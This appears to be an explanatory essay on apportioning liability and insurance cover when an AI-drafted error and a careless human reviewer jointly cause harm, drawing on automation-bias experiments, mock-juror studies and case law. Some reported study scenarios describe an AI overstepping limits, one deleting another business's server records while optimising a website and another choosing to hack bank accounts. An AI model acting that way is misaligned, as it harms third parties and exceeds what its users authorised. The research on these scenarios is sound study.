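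This 50/50 split ignores how badly each party behaved. It would be the same if the vendor had tested the tool for years and the supervisor had been asleep. It also depends on how many causes one counts. If the contractor's rushed schedule was a third necessary cause, each cause gets a third, and the contractor's side goes from bearing half the loss to two-thirds. A jury can reasonably depart from 50/50 for either reason, so the calculation is best seen as a starting point for cases where nothing more is known.

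The result changes if a careful check might also have missed the error. If a careful check was certain to miss it, the AI's error adds the full loss whichever fault is counted first, so the Shapley value assigns the whole loss to the AI. This matches the but-for test, under which a lapse that made no difference is not a cause.

Most real errors fall in between. If a careful check would have caught the error with probability *q*, the lapse adds nothing when it comes first and an expected *q* × $1,000,000 when it comes second. Its Shapley share is therefore *q*/2. Courts instead apply the more-likely-than-not standard, which is all or nothing.

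| Chance that a careful check would have caught the error | Shapley share of the AI's error | Shapley share of the lapse | Is the lapse a but-for cause in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $700,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $750,000 | $250,000 | No |
| 30% | $850,000 | $150,000 | No |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | No |

In the 30% row, the supervisor's carelessness raised the risk to the tenant, but a court would treat it as irrelevant to the loss. Both parties therefore have good reason to dispute what a careful reviewer would have caught.

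### Catch rates in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The boiler supervisor arguably made both, by approving a bad draft and overlooking a danger the draft left out.

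An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) resembles the boiler case more than most. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent". According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the participants did not adequately address the errors, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%. If the contractor's supervisors caught only 30%, they would let 70 dangerous procedures through each year, and the expected loss would be $3.5 million instead of $500,000.

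The best-known experiment is an older one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers did better but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

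Other researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, then count how often they switch to a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. These figures are far lower than the mammography results, but they measure something narrower, because they leave out errors of omission and everyone had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which forming an opinion first was enough on its own to reduce over-reliance.

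The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI. A contractor that gives supervisors two minutes per draft is probably reducing the share of errors they catch, but these experiments don't show by how much.

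Some results are much more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90%, which is close to the rate in the contractor's example. Reviewers may have been more alert because they expected so many errors. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and the people overseeing the system usually identified them.

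The choice of participants may explain part of the spread. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little stake in the outcome. This gives some reason to expect more from a boiler supervisor than from a survey participant. But the physicians who missed most of the planted errors were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone is not enough.

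People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which editors planted weaknesses in medical manuscripts. In one, 221 peer reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only a little. The law requires reasonable care, and a reasonable expert may miss many errors, so a missed error is weak evidence of carelessness.

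The boiler error was an omission, which a reviewer cannot find by reading the draft alone. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which examines AI-written medical notes, cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure the paper treats as optimistic. Its own experiments tested AI reviewers, which did little better than chance when they judged a note as a whole. They did much better when they first listed the facts the note should contain and then checked for each one. The supervisor could do the same by listing the manual's safety checks before opening the AI's draft. This would also keep the draft from shaping the supervisor's idea of a complete procedure.

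Catch rates range from 25% to almost 90%, which is too wide a spread to give a court a default figure. The rate for the boiler omission should be towards the upper end, because the reviewer only has to compare two short documents. If the error were in an AI-drafted medical summary or legal analysis, a claimant's lawyers could find it hard to show that a careful reviewer would probably have caught it.

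### Records that could settle the question

A log of the review itself would be better evidence if it kept the request, the AI's draft, the software version, any warnings and every change the reviewer made. Yao's proposal to use the exchange between user and AI as the main evidence would cover much of this. The log would show whether the valve check was missing from the AI's draft or someone deleted it later, which could decide the vendor's case.

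Records of how long a reviewer spent on a draft help to prove carelessness. If the supervisor had the draft open for forty seconds and never opened the manual, jurors can recognize the carelessness without an expert. But the records do little to prove causation, because they don't show what the supervisor would have found in twenty minutes.

Asking reviewers how carefully they worked is a poor way to find out. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 6.2% of 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly at scans the AI had labelled negative. The radiologists may be right about themselves, but the mammography readers would probably have given similar answers.

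Replay means running the same version of the AI on the same request many times. If 60 of 100 runs leave out the valve check, the AI had a fault that the vendor should have found in ordinary testing. If only one does, the vendor can argue that it took reasonable care, although a strict liability claim might still succeed. Because generative models vary from run to run, replay can estimate how often the error occurs but can't reconstruct the original event. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, three runs of one AI reviewer on the same notes with the same settings scored between 0.508 and 0.603, where 0.5 is chance. Replay also requires the old version, which the vendor may not have kept if the customer's contract didn't require it.

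Blind re-review addresses the but-for question most directly. An expert could mix the faulty draft with nine sound ones and give all ten to 20 supervisors, along with the manuals and the usual amount of time. If 17 of them find the missing check, the original supervisor's lapse very probably made the difference, whereas if only six do, it probably didn't. The expert wouldn't mention the accident, because supervisors who knew that a valve had stuck would look for that problem and spoil the test.

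Blinding can also remove information a reviewer should have. A physician who re-graded ten facts for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* confirmed one as critical in a quick blind pass and six after the researchers lifted the blinding. About half of the difference came from context the physician had not weighed the first time. The supervisors in a re-review would therefore need all the information the original supervisor had.

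Test conditions can bias the result in either direction. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment with chest X-rays, lists two common problems: participants know that they are in a study and face no lawsuit if they err, and the cases contain far more disease than a normal day's work. A supervisor who expects to find errors will look harder than one who has approved 200 good drafts in a row.

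Firms may hesitate to keep such records because they could be used as evidence against a careless reviewer as well as in defence of a careful one. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep permanent records of the AI's findings on the images. If a radiologist overrides a finding that later proves correct, the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury what the radiologist dismissed. In the survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% were concerned about their legal position when overriding the AI.

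### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Even with good records, jurors have to turn the facts into percentages, and some of them want to blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when the law doesn't let jurors assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and gave each two of four invented cases with losses of $100,000. In one case, an AI asked to speed up a restaurant's website deleted another business's records from a shared server. The others involved a faked kidnapping call, a harmful diet and a leaked manuscript.

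Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company behind it and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how their percentages would affect the money and divided the fault a third time, with a calculator on the screen. Nguyen and colleagues call the company behind the AI the deployer, but it also built the system, so it corresponds to the vendor in the boiler case.

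In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and server cases, where the AI's own behaviour contributed to the harm. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used in daily life were barely more likely to blame the AI.

Three participants gave identical answers in the manuscript case at first, then diverged when they could no longer blame the AI:

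| | Victim | Vendor | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the vendor. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C shifted blame towards the victim and user, and reduced the vendor's share although there were 15 extra points to distribute. Under several liability, the vendor would pay $30,000 on C's answer and $55,000 on A's.

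Nguyen and colleagues call this movement blame leakage and measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the vendor should absorb all the AI's blame. By that measure, B and C both show leakage, as do 73% of the records in which someone had blamed the AI. The second assumes that the blame should spread in proportion. C then shows leakage but B does not, and the share of those records showing it falls to 27%. The 73% figure depends on a view about what vendors owe that a jury need not share. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people compare the remaining parties.

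The experiment differs from a joint loss in ways that limit what it can predict. The users were private individuals and a small-business owner, not employees whose job was to check the AI's work. The victims in all four cases had contributed to their own losses, which gave participants a reason to blame them that they would not have with a tenant asleep upstairs. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and they answered alone, without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

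### Jurors and liability thresholds

The third phase tested whether people adjust their findings to get the payment they want. Some participants learned about a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes defendants liable for the whole award once they bear 51% of the fault. Ten of these participants' 258 records (3.9%) crossed the threshold that applied, compared with 2.3% among participants who had learned only about proportional rules.

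None of the four rules had a statistically reliable effect by itself. Together, they made a finding on the side of the threshold that helped the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who crossed the threshold seldom admitted to thinking about money. One raised the vendor's fault from 10% to exactly 51% and explained it with an assumption about the vendor's promises that appeared nowhere in the case. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before.

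Evidence from real trials suggests that jurors may respond more than this. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so bars the claim. That study compared different states, so something other than the rule may explain the difference. But the experiment may also have understated the effect, because its participants had not met a real victim, as jurors have, and only some of them started close enough to a threshold to be tempted to change their answer.

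Nguyen and colleagues use both sets of results to propose an exception to several liability. When two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm, the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. If jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who has no money, the victim could still recover that share from the company behind the AI. They take the small threshold effects as a sign that jurors would not often find an innocent company at fault to reach its money. They point to Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but keep joint liability for some pollution cases.

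The proposal would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the AI-blaming records, because the victim's own share is still deducted from the award. It also assumes that the user is usually poorer than the company behind the AI. But in a joint loss the user is a firm, which may be better able to pay than a young vendor. The boiler contractor could then have to cover the vendor's $300,000 in a state that would otherwise have limited its liability to $600,000. That would help the tenant, but it would make the contractor's liability insurer a guarantor of its customers' software suppliers.

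### Blame for the AI, its user and its developer

Participants in Nguyen's experiment had to make their figures add up to 100%. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) instead asked people in Britain and the United States to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. All five of their studies used versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts.

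When a user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. Participants mostly blamed whoever had made the harmful choice, but they also judged people more harshly than machines in the same role. A person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders got 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders.

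Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI, even though participants did not have to take points from one party to give them to another. Splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its instructions had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. A lawyer for the boiler contractor might therefore benefit from naming both the company that built the model and the one that sold the product. A vendor's lawyer would prefer to refer only to "the software".

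These ratings are of a dramatic crime, so they are weak evidence of how people would assign blame for a missing line in a maintenance procedure. The maintenance case involved no intent to harm, and the supervisor's whole job was to catch mistakes. Carro and Lagnado also note that earlier studies disagree about whether people blame AI more or less than humans, with different results for cars, medicine and farming.

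### Radiologists before mock jurors

Several experiments involve a professional whose work overlaps with an AI's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI had found the bleed.

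When the AI also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%. This version is the closest to a joint loss, and there was no sign in it that using a faulty AI made the radiologist look worse. When participants also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the figure fell to a third. A reviewer who can show the jury the tool's error rate may therefore gain some sympathy, though a plaintiff could use that rate to argue that the reviewer had fair warning.

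The order of work also affects jurors. A later study by members of the same team, published in March 2026, presented 282 mock jurors with the same missed bleed after a correct AI alert. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions, so the documented first look lowered the share finding a breach by about 20 points. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second look helps when the AI also misses the problem, as happens in a joint loss.

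Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The patient came to harm in every scenario. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, American adults gave doctors 5.45 for accepting advice that matched standard care and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they gave 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to matter. German adults and German physicians responded in broadly the same way. The physicians' views are relevant because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts.

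So mock jurors were fairly forgiving of a doctor who followed unusual AI advice that ended badly, and harder on one who overruled good advice. A reviewer who wants to avoid being sued could decide from this to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that current biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. This is a problem for firms that rely on human review and for insurers that require it as a condition of cover, because a reviewer reduces losses only by disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

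These mock jurors judged only whether the doctor had acted reasonably or was liable, so none of them could assign part of the blame to the AI's maker. A radiologist might fare even better with the maker as a co-defendant, if the effect that Carro and Lagnado found carries over to court.

### The moral crumple zone

Nguyen and colleagues connect their findings to the "moral crumple zone", the subject of a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

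A human reviewer seems especially easy to blame, because the supervisor's signature is on the procedure, while the vendor's engineers are far away and nobody can cross-examine the software. The closest experimental support is a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite. When a human driver and an automated car shared the driving and both made mistakes, participants blamed the car less than the driver. The Benavides jury likewise assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. That verdict is weak evidence, though, because McGee was speeding, had a foot on the accelerator and could have stopped the car, so a large share may have been fair.

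Nguyen's own results fit the crumple zone idea less well. Of the 97 records in which the AI was blamed, some of that blame shifted to the user in 48 and to the victim in 40, including 17 in which it shifted to both. By the stricter proportional measure, the figures were 16 for the user and 13 for the victim. In a crumple zone, the blame should fall on the operator, but the victims here weren't operating anything. The pattern looks more like a general reluctance to put all the blame on the company.

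Several results suggest the opposite. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies blamed the AI more than its user when the AI had chosen the harmful method, and they blamed the user less once the developer appeared. A 2023 study by Lima and colleagues found that people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines caused. Mock jurors judged the radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed no more harshly than one who had worked without AI.

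The idea is most plausible where the person had a clear duty to watch the machine and jurors see the machine as just a tool. The boiler supervisor is in roughly that position, so the contractor should not count on jurors' sympathy. But Elish was concerned with people who had little real control, and the supervisor had a manual and the authority to reject the draft. The description fits better if the contractor allowed only two minutes per review, because the supervisor would then take the blame for a check that the contractor had made almost impossible.

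Even then, the supervisor will probably not have to pay for misplaced blame, because the contractor is liable for the supervisor's share. An outside engineer who reviewed the drafts under contract would not have this protection.

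## What insurance law does when a covered and an excluded cause combine

When a policy covers one cause of a loss and excludes another, courts have four main rules for deciding whether the insurer pays in full or not at all. The rule depends on where the dispute arises, how the insurer worded the exclusion, and whether the policy insures property or liability. A jury's percentages of fault do not determine whether the boiler contractor's insurer has to pay.

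### Efficient proximate cause

Under the efficient proximate cause rule, a court identifies the causes of the loss and decides which was predominant. The insurer pays for the whole loss if the policy covers that cause, and nothing if the policy excludes it. The other causes do not affect the result, even if the loss could not have happened without them.

In *Garvey*, a couple noticed in August 1978 that an addition to their California house had begun to pull away from the main building. They had an "all risk" policy, which covers any physical loss except those it excludes. Their policy excluded earth movement but not careless building work. State Farm blamed earth movement and refused the claim, while the Garveys blamed the builder. The trial judge ruled that the policy applied because the builder's carelessness was at least one proximate cause, and a jury awarded $47,000 in benefits and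 general damages and $1 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of California sent the case back for a jury to decide which cause had predominated. The experts disagreed on that question, and one thought the creeping hillside had played no part in the addition's movement but had contributed to the damage to the deck.

Read literally, a section of California's Insurance Code removes cover whenever the loss would not have happened but for an excluded peril. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963). A builder had put a house on loose fill and carelessly installed a sewer line. The line broke, water soaked the ground and the house sank. The policy excluded sinking ground, which was plainly a but-for cause of the damage. The court thought it absurd to deny the claim on that basis when a covered peril, the careless installation, had proximately caused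 the loss.

*Sabella* described the efficient cause both as the one "that sets others in motion" and as the predominating one. The majority in *Garvey* chose the second description because people could take the first to mean the earliest cause. Justice Mosk, dissenting, preferred to go by sequence when one cause had led to the other, so the insurer would pay only if the covered cause had set off the excluded one. Sequence is often easier to prove than predominance, which has no unit of measurement. But under his approach, an insurer would have to pay for the whole loss even if a trivial covered event had set off a large excluded one.

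### Concurrent cause

Under the concurrent cause rule, the court checks whether a covered cause was independent of the excluded one and was itself a proximate cause of the loss. If so, the policy pays in full, even if the excluded cause contributed more.

California's version comes from *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973), the California Supreme Court case about the hunter with the filed trigger. The bullet paralysed the passenger, Vanida Neilson, who sued for $500,000. The hunter, Wayne Partridge, had a car policy with a limit of $15,000 and a homeowner's policy with a limit of $25,000. Under a settlement with State Farm, Neilson would receive $40,000 if the court ruled that the homeowner's policy also covered the accident, and $15,000 if it did not.

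The court imagined that Partridge had filed the trigger and lent the gun to a friend, who then drove carelessly and shot a passenger. Both men would be liable. The friend's car insurance would cover his liability for the driving, and Partridge's homeowner's policy would cover his liability for filing the trigger. The court saw no reason for the homeowner's insurer to avoid paying just because one man had both filed the trigger and driven carelessly. Filing the trigger alone was enough to make Partridge liable, and State Farm admitted that it would have had to pay if the gun had gone off while he was running through the woods.

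The policyholder also does not have to divide the damage between the causes. The State of California claimed on its liability policies for pollution that included two "sudden and accidental" overflows, which the policies covered. The insurers argued that the State could not prove which damage came from the overflows. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule*, the court applied *Partridge* and let the claim go to trial.

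### Property policies and liability policies

In *Garvey*, the court kept this rule out of property insurance partly because all-risk policies are so broad. Exclusions are their main limits, and a homeowner can nearly always find some contributing cause that isn't excluded, such as a builder's carelessness. If any such cause were enough for cover, an "all risk" policy would become an "all loss" policy, and other customers would pay through their premiums. A liability policy has a further limit, because the insurer pays only if the policyholder is legally liable to someone.

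A court can name one proximate cause of a loss when deciding insurance cover and another when deciding liability. Song's *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* gives *Sabella* as an example. The leaking pipe was the proximate cause in the homeowners' insurance claim, while the builder's negligence was the proximate cause in their claim against the builder.

Justice Kaufman agreed with the result in *Garvey* but thought *Partridge* was wrong, because it used a rule about fault to interpret a contract. Kaufman changed the court's example so that the careless driver had only homeowner's insurance and the man who filed the trigger had only car insurance. Both men would still be liable, but neither insurer would pay. Kaufman also doubted that the two causes were independent, since the bump in the ground set off the hair trigger.

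Kaufman was right that being liable does not give anyone insurance cover. But Partridge did have a policy that covered carelessness with guns, so the example doesn't settle how far that policy's exclusion for cars should reach. Kaufman also accepted that liability cover involves a public interest that property cover may lack, because injured people who go uncompensated may need public support.

Florida has extended the concurrent cause rule to property insurance, but only when no cause predominates. According to Midpage's summary of the case, John Sebo bought a house in Naples, Florida, in 2005, and it soon began to leak. Hurricane Wilma worsened the damage, and the house was eventually beyond repair. American Home Assurance paid $50,000 for mould but refused most of the claim because the policy excluded faulty design and construction.

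In 2016 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled for Sebo. Rain and wind had combined with the defects, and the judges saw "no reasonable way to distinguish the proximate cause" (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Florida Supreme Court clarifies causation analysis for first party claims*). A Florida court therefore looks first for an efficient proximate cause. If it cannot find one, a single covered cause is enough for the whole loss to be covered, as Carlton Fields explains, unless the insurer has clearly written the policy to prevent that.

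### The English rule for equal causes

English courts, by contrast, generally apply the exclusion when a covered cause and an excluded cause were about equally effective, so the insurer pays nothing. They first look for the cause that was proximate "in efficiency", meaning the most effective cause rather than the most recent. If one cause dominates, it decides the claim.

The leading case, *Wayne Tank*, resembles the boiler case more closely than the American cases do, because it combined a faulty product with a failure to watch it. According to a 1972 report of the first trial in Lloyd's Law Reports, Wayne Tank installed a storage tank at a plasticine mill, with a plastic pipe to carry stearine, a waxy material that has to stay warm to flow. An employee switched on the heating tape around the pipe and left the installation unattended. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and a fire destroyed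 the mill. Wayne Tank's liability policy covered the employee's carelessness but excluded losses caused by the nature of goods it supplied.

In *Wayne Tank and Pump Company Ltd v Employers Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd*, the Court of Appeal ruled for the insurer in 1973. Two of the three judges thought that the unsuitable pipe was the dominant cause. Lord Justice Cairns thought that both causes were effective and that the exclusion applied anyway. The reasoning in the case is that an exclusion is meant to remove losses that the policy would otherwise cover, so the presence of a covered cause is no reason to ignore it.

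The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this reasoning in *Derksen v. 539938 Ontario Ltd* (2001). A contractor's employee left a steel plate unsecured on a truck while clearing a work site, then drove onto the highway. The plate flew off and went through the window of a school bus, killing one child and injuring three. The contractor's general liability policy excluded the use of vehicles, but the court held that both it and the car policy covered the accident because the careless clean-up was a separate cause, according to Alexander Holburn's *Who (or What) Dunnit?*. vLex's *Does Derksen 'Bazooka' Wayne Tank?* reports that the court saw no compelling reason to favour the exclusion. An insurer that wanted that result could write it into the policy. Under this approach, the party that drafts the policy bears the loss if it leaves the point unclear.

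Even in England, the insurer pays if the policy neither covers nor excludes the second cause. In *The Miss Jay Jay*, rough seas damaged a badly designed yacht. The policy covered damage by the sea and did not exclude bad design, so the owner recovered. Song argues that lawyers have overstated the importance of both cases, because English courts nearly always settle on a single proximate cause. They often do so by defining the two risks so that only one fits the facts.

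The UK Supreme Court's judgment on Covid-19 losses in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021) may make findings of several causes more common. Some businesses had cover for interruption caused by a disease within a set distance of their premises, such as 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed restrictions even if nobody within that distance had been ill, so the local cases were not but-for causes. The court held that each case of illness before the restrictions, near or far, was a "separate and equally effective cause" of them, and that one local case was enough.

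Song recounts the court's comparison with 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. The policies had not excluded the distant cases of Covid-19, so those cases did not defeat the businesses' claims. If the policies had excluded them, the *Wayne Tank* rule would have favoured the insurers.

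Fenchurch Law therefore sees a risk for policyholders that exclusions will apply more often if courts find several proximate causes more often. The University of Exeter lost a claim in this way in 2023, after the controlled detonation of a Second World War bomb damaged its property in February 2021. The Estates Gazette reports that the courts treated the wartime dropping of the bomb and its detonation decades later as about equally effective causes, so an exclusion for war applied. But the rule is only a presumption about what the contract means. Hailsham Chambers' *A blast from the past* quotes the Court of Appeal as saying that the exclusion will "usually prevail".

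An exclusion normally applies only if the excluded cause is also a proximate cause of the loss. In another 2023 case, a garage claimed for damage involving leaked petrol, and Allianz relied on an exclusion for pollution or contamination. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the importance of the proximate cause requirement*, two of the three appeal judges ruled against Allianz because pollution, though involved in the damage, was not its proximate cause.

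### Anti-concurrent causation clauses

Insurers can try to avoid all these comparisons by adding an anti-concurrent causation clause to the policy. Under such a clause, the insurer pays nothing if it shows that an excluded cause contributed to the loss, whatever else contributed.

Harrington's *Concurrent Causation* traces American insurers' concern to two decisions that followed *Partridge*. In 1982 a federal appeal court let homeowners claim for a flood, which their policy excluded, because a water district had failed to provide proper flood defences. In 1983 a California court allowed a claim for a house that slid from its foundation after heavy rain, because someone had carelessly damaged a drain. Floods and landslides often involve some human failing, so an insurer could not rely on its exclusions if every such failing restored cover.

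The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, revised its wording, and its current property form excludes the listed losses "regardless of any other cause or event that contributes concurrently or in any sequence". Such wording can defeat a claim even when a covered cause did most of the damage. In Colorado, the roof of a public building collapsed after a record snowfall. A jury attributed 90% of the damage to the weight of the snow, which the policy covered, and 10% to other causes, including excluded ones. The Colorado Court of Appeals held that the insurer owed nothing.

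According to a law firm's count cited by Harrington, courts in 31 states and the District of Columbia had clearly enforced anti-concurrent causation clauses by October 2017. Arizona, Hawaii and Mississippi also enforced them but had allowed exceptions, while Florida, Illinois and Ohio had not definitively ruled. Mississippi became the main place where the clauses were tested in court after Hurricane Katrina. Harrington names California and West Virginia as states that refuse to enforce the clauses, at least in full. Courts in Washington and North Dakota have also refused to let them override the efficient proximate cause rule.

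California's position comes from *Howell v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co.* (1990), a landslide case in which the Court of Appeal held that an insurer cannot use policy wording to avoid paying when a covered peril was the efficient proximate cause of the loss. In *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Von Der Lieth* (1991), the state's Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that other people's carelessness was the efficient proximate cause of an earth-movement loss, so State Farm had to pay.

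Massachusetts courts see no public interest that would justify overriding the parties' contract, according to Porter Wright. Lawyers for policyholders reply that few customers know what they have agreed to. Anderson Kill's *Anti-Concurrent Causation Clauses Can Erase Your Property Coverage* (2008) calls the clauses a "mega exclusion" and notes that they appear in an introduction to a policy's exclusions and affect every exclusion that follows. The Colorado roof example supports the lawyers' complaint, because a building owner who had read the policy carefully would probably still have expected some payment when snow did 90% of the damage.

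### "Arising out of" in exclusions

Liability exclusions often rely on a shorter phrase, such as injury "arising out of" the use of a car. American courts disagree about how strong a connection this phrase requires.

The car policy in *Partridge* covered injuries arising out of the use of the car, and the homeowner's policy excluded injuries described in the same words. State Farm argued that the words had to mean the same thing in both policies, so that exactly one policy would apply. The court disagreed. It held that the phrase includes injuries with "almost any causal relation" to the car in a clause that grants cover, but that courts read it narrowly in an exclusion because they interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Both policies could therefore cover the same injury. The court added that Partridge would have won even if the exclusion clearly applied to the driving,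 because the filed trigger was a separate covered cause.

New York courts read exclusions much more broadly. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd* (1996), the state's highest court held that "based on" and "arising out of" mean the same thing and that neither is ambiguous. An exclusion with either phrase applies if the victim would have no claim but for the excluded event. Every joint loss has at least two but-for causes, so the exclusion applies whenever one of them is excluded. Either phrase can therefore give a New York insurer much the same protection as an anti-concurrent causation clause.

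### Claims for careless supervision

The phrase matters most when the victim sues someone for failing to prevent an excluded harm. In April 1991 an attacker assaulted Lynette Hunter in an apartment building that Creative Housing owned and managed. Hunter sued the company for careless supervision, management and control of the premises. Its liability policy excluded claims "based on Assault and Battery", but Creative Housing argued that Hunter's claim was based on the company's own carelessness.

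The New York court ruled for the insurer, Mount Vernon. The company's carelessness might have been a proximate cause of Hunter's injuries, but that was relevant to its liability, not its insurance cover. The court reasoned that "the operative act giving rise to any recovery is the assault", whether the attacker was a stranger or an employee. It had ruled similarly a year earlier in *U.S. Underwriters Insurance v. Val-Blue Corp* (1995), after a nightclub's security guard shot an off-duty police officer. The officer's claims for careless hiring and supervision could not succeed without proof of the shooting, so the exclusion applied to them too.

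California courts have reached similar results by examining whether the lapse was independent of the excluded cause. In the California Court of Appeal's *Farmers Ins. Exchange v. Superior Court* (2013), a homeowner's policy excluded injuries involving vehicles. According to GMSR's *Court of Appeal holds that motor vehicle exclusion in a homeowners insurance*, an account by the insurer's lawyers, the grandmother was distracted and let the children run out to greet their grandfather as he arrived in his truck. He drove forward and killed one of them.

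The court ruled that the homeowner's policy did not apply. Gordon Rees' *Auto Exclusion in Homeowner Policy Enforced* explains that the grandmother's inattention was negligent only because it exposed the child to the truck. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Negligent Supervision Claim for Driveway Accident Barred by Auto Exclusion* contrasts this with Partridge's gun, which could have gone off anywhere.

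This test can remove cover even for a lasting hazard. GMSR's *Fire Insurance Exchange v. Vasquez* describes a landlord who divided a property so that one home's only door opened onto a shared driveway, with no barrier. The landlord later backed a truck down the driveway and killed a toddler who had just come out. The layout had been dangerous from the start, but only because of vehicles, so the vehicle exclusion applied.

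Illinois sets an even higher bar for escaping a vehicle exclusion. Careless supervision must be the sole proximate cause of the injury, the Illinois Appellate Court said in a case that drew on an earlier dispute over a bus accident. An article in Claims Journal (2014) argues that such results are right because the injury could not have happened without the vehicle, whatever legal theory the victim's lawyers choose. Otherwise, careful pleading could defeat the exclusion in almost any accident, since someone can usually be accused of failing to prevent it.

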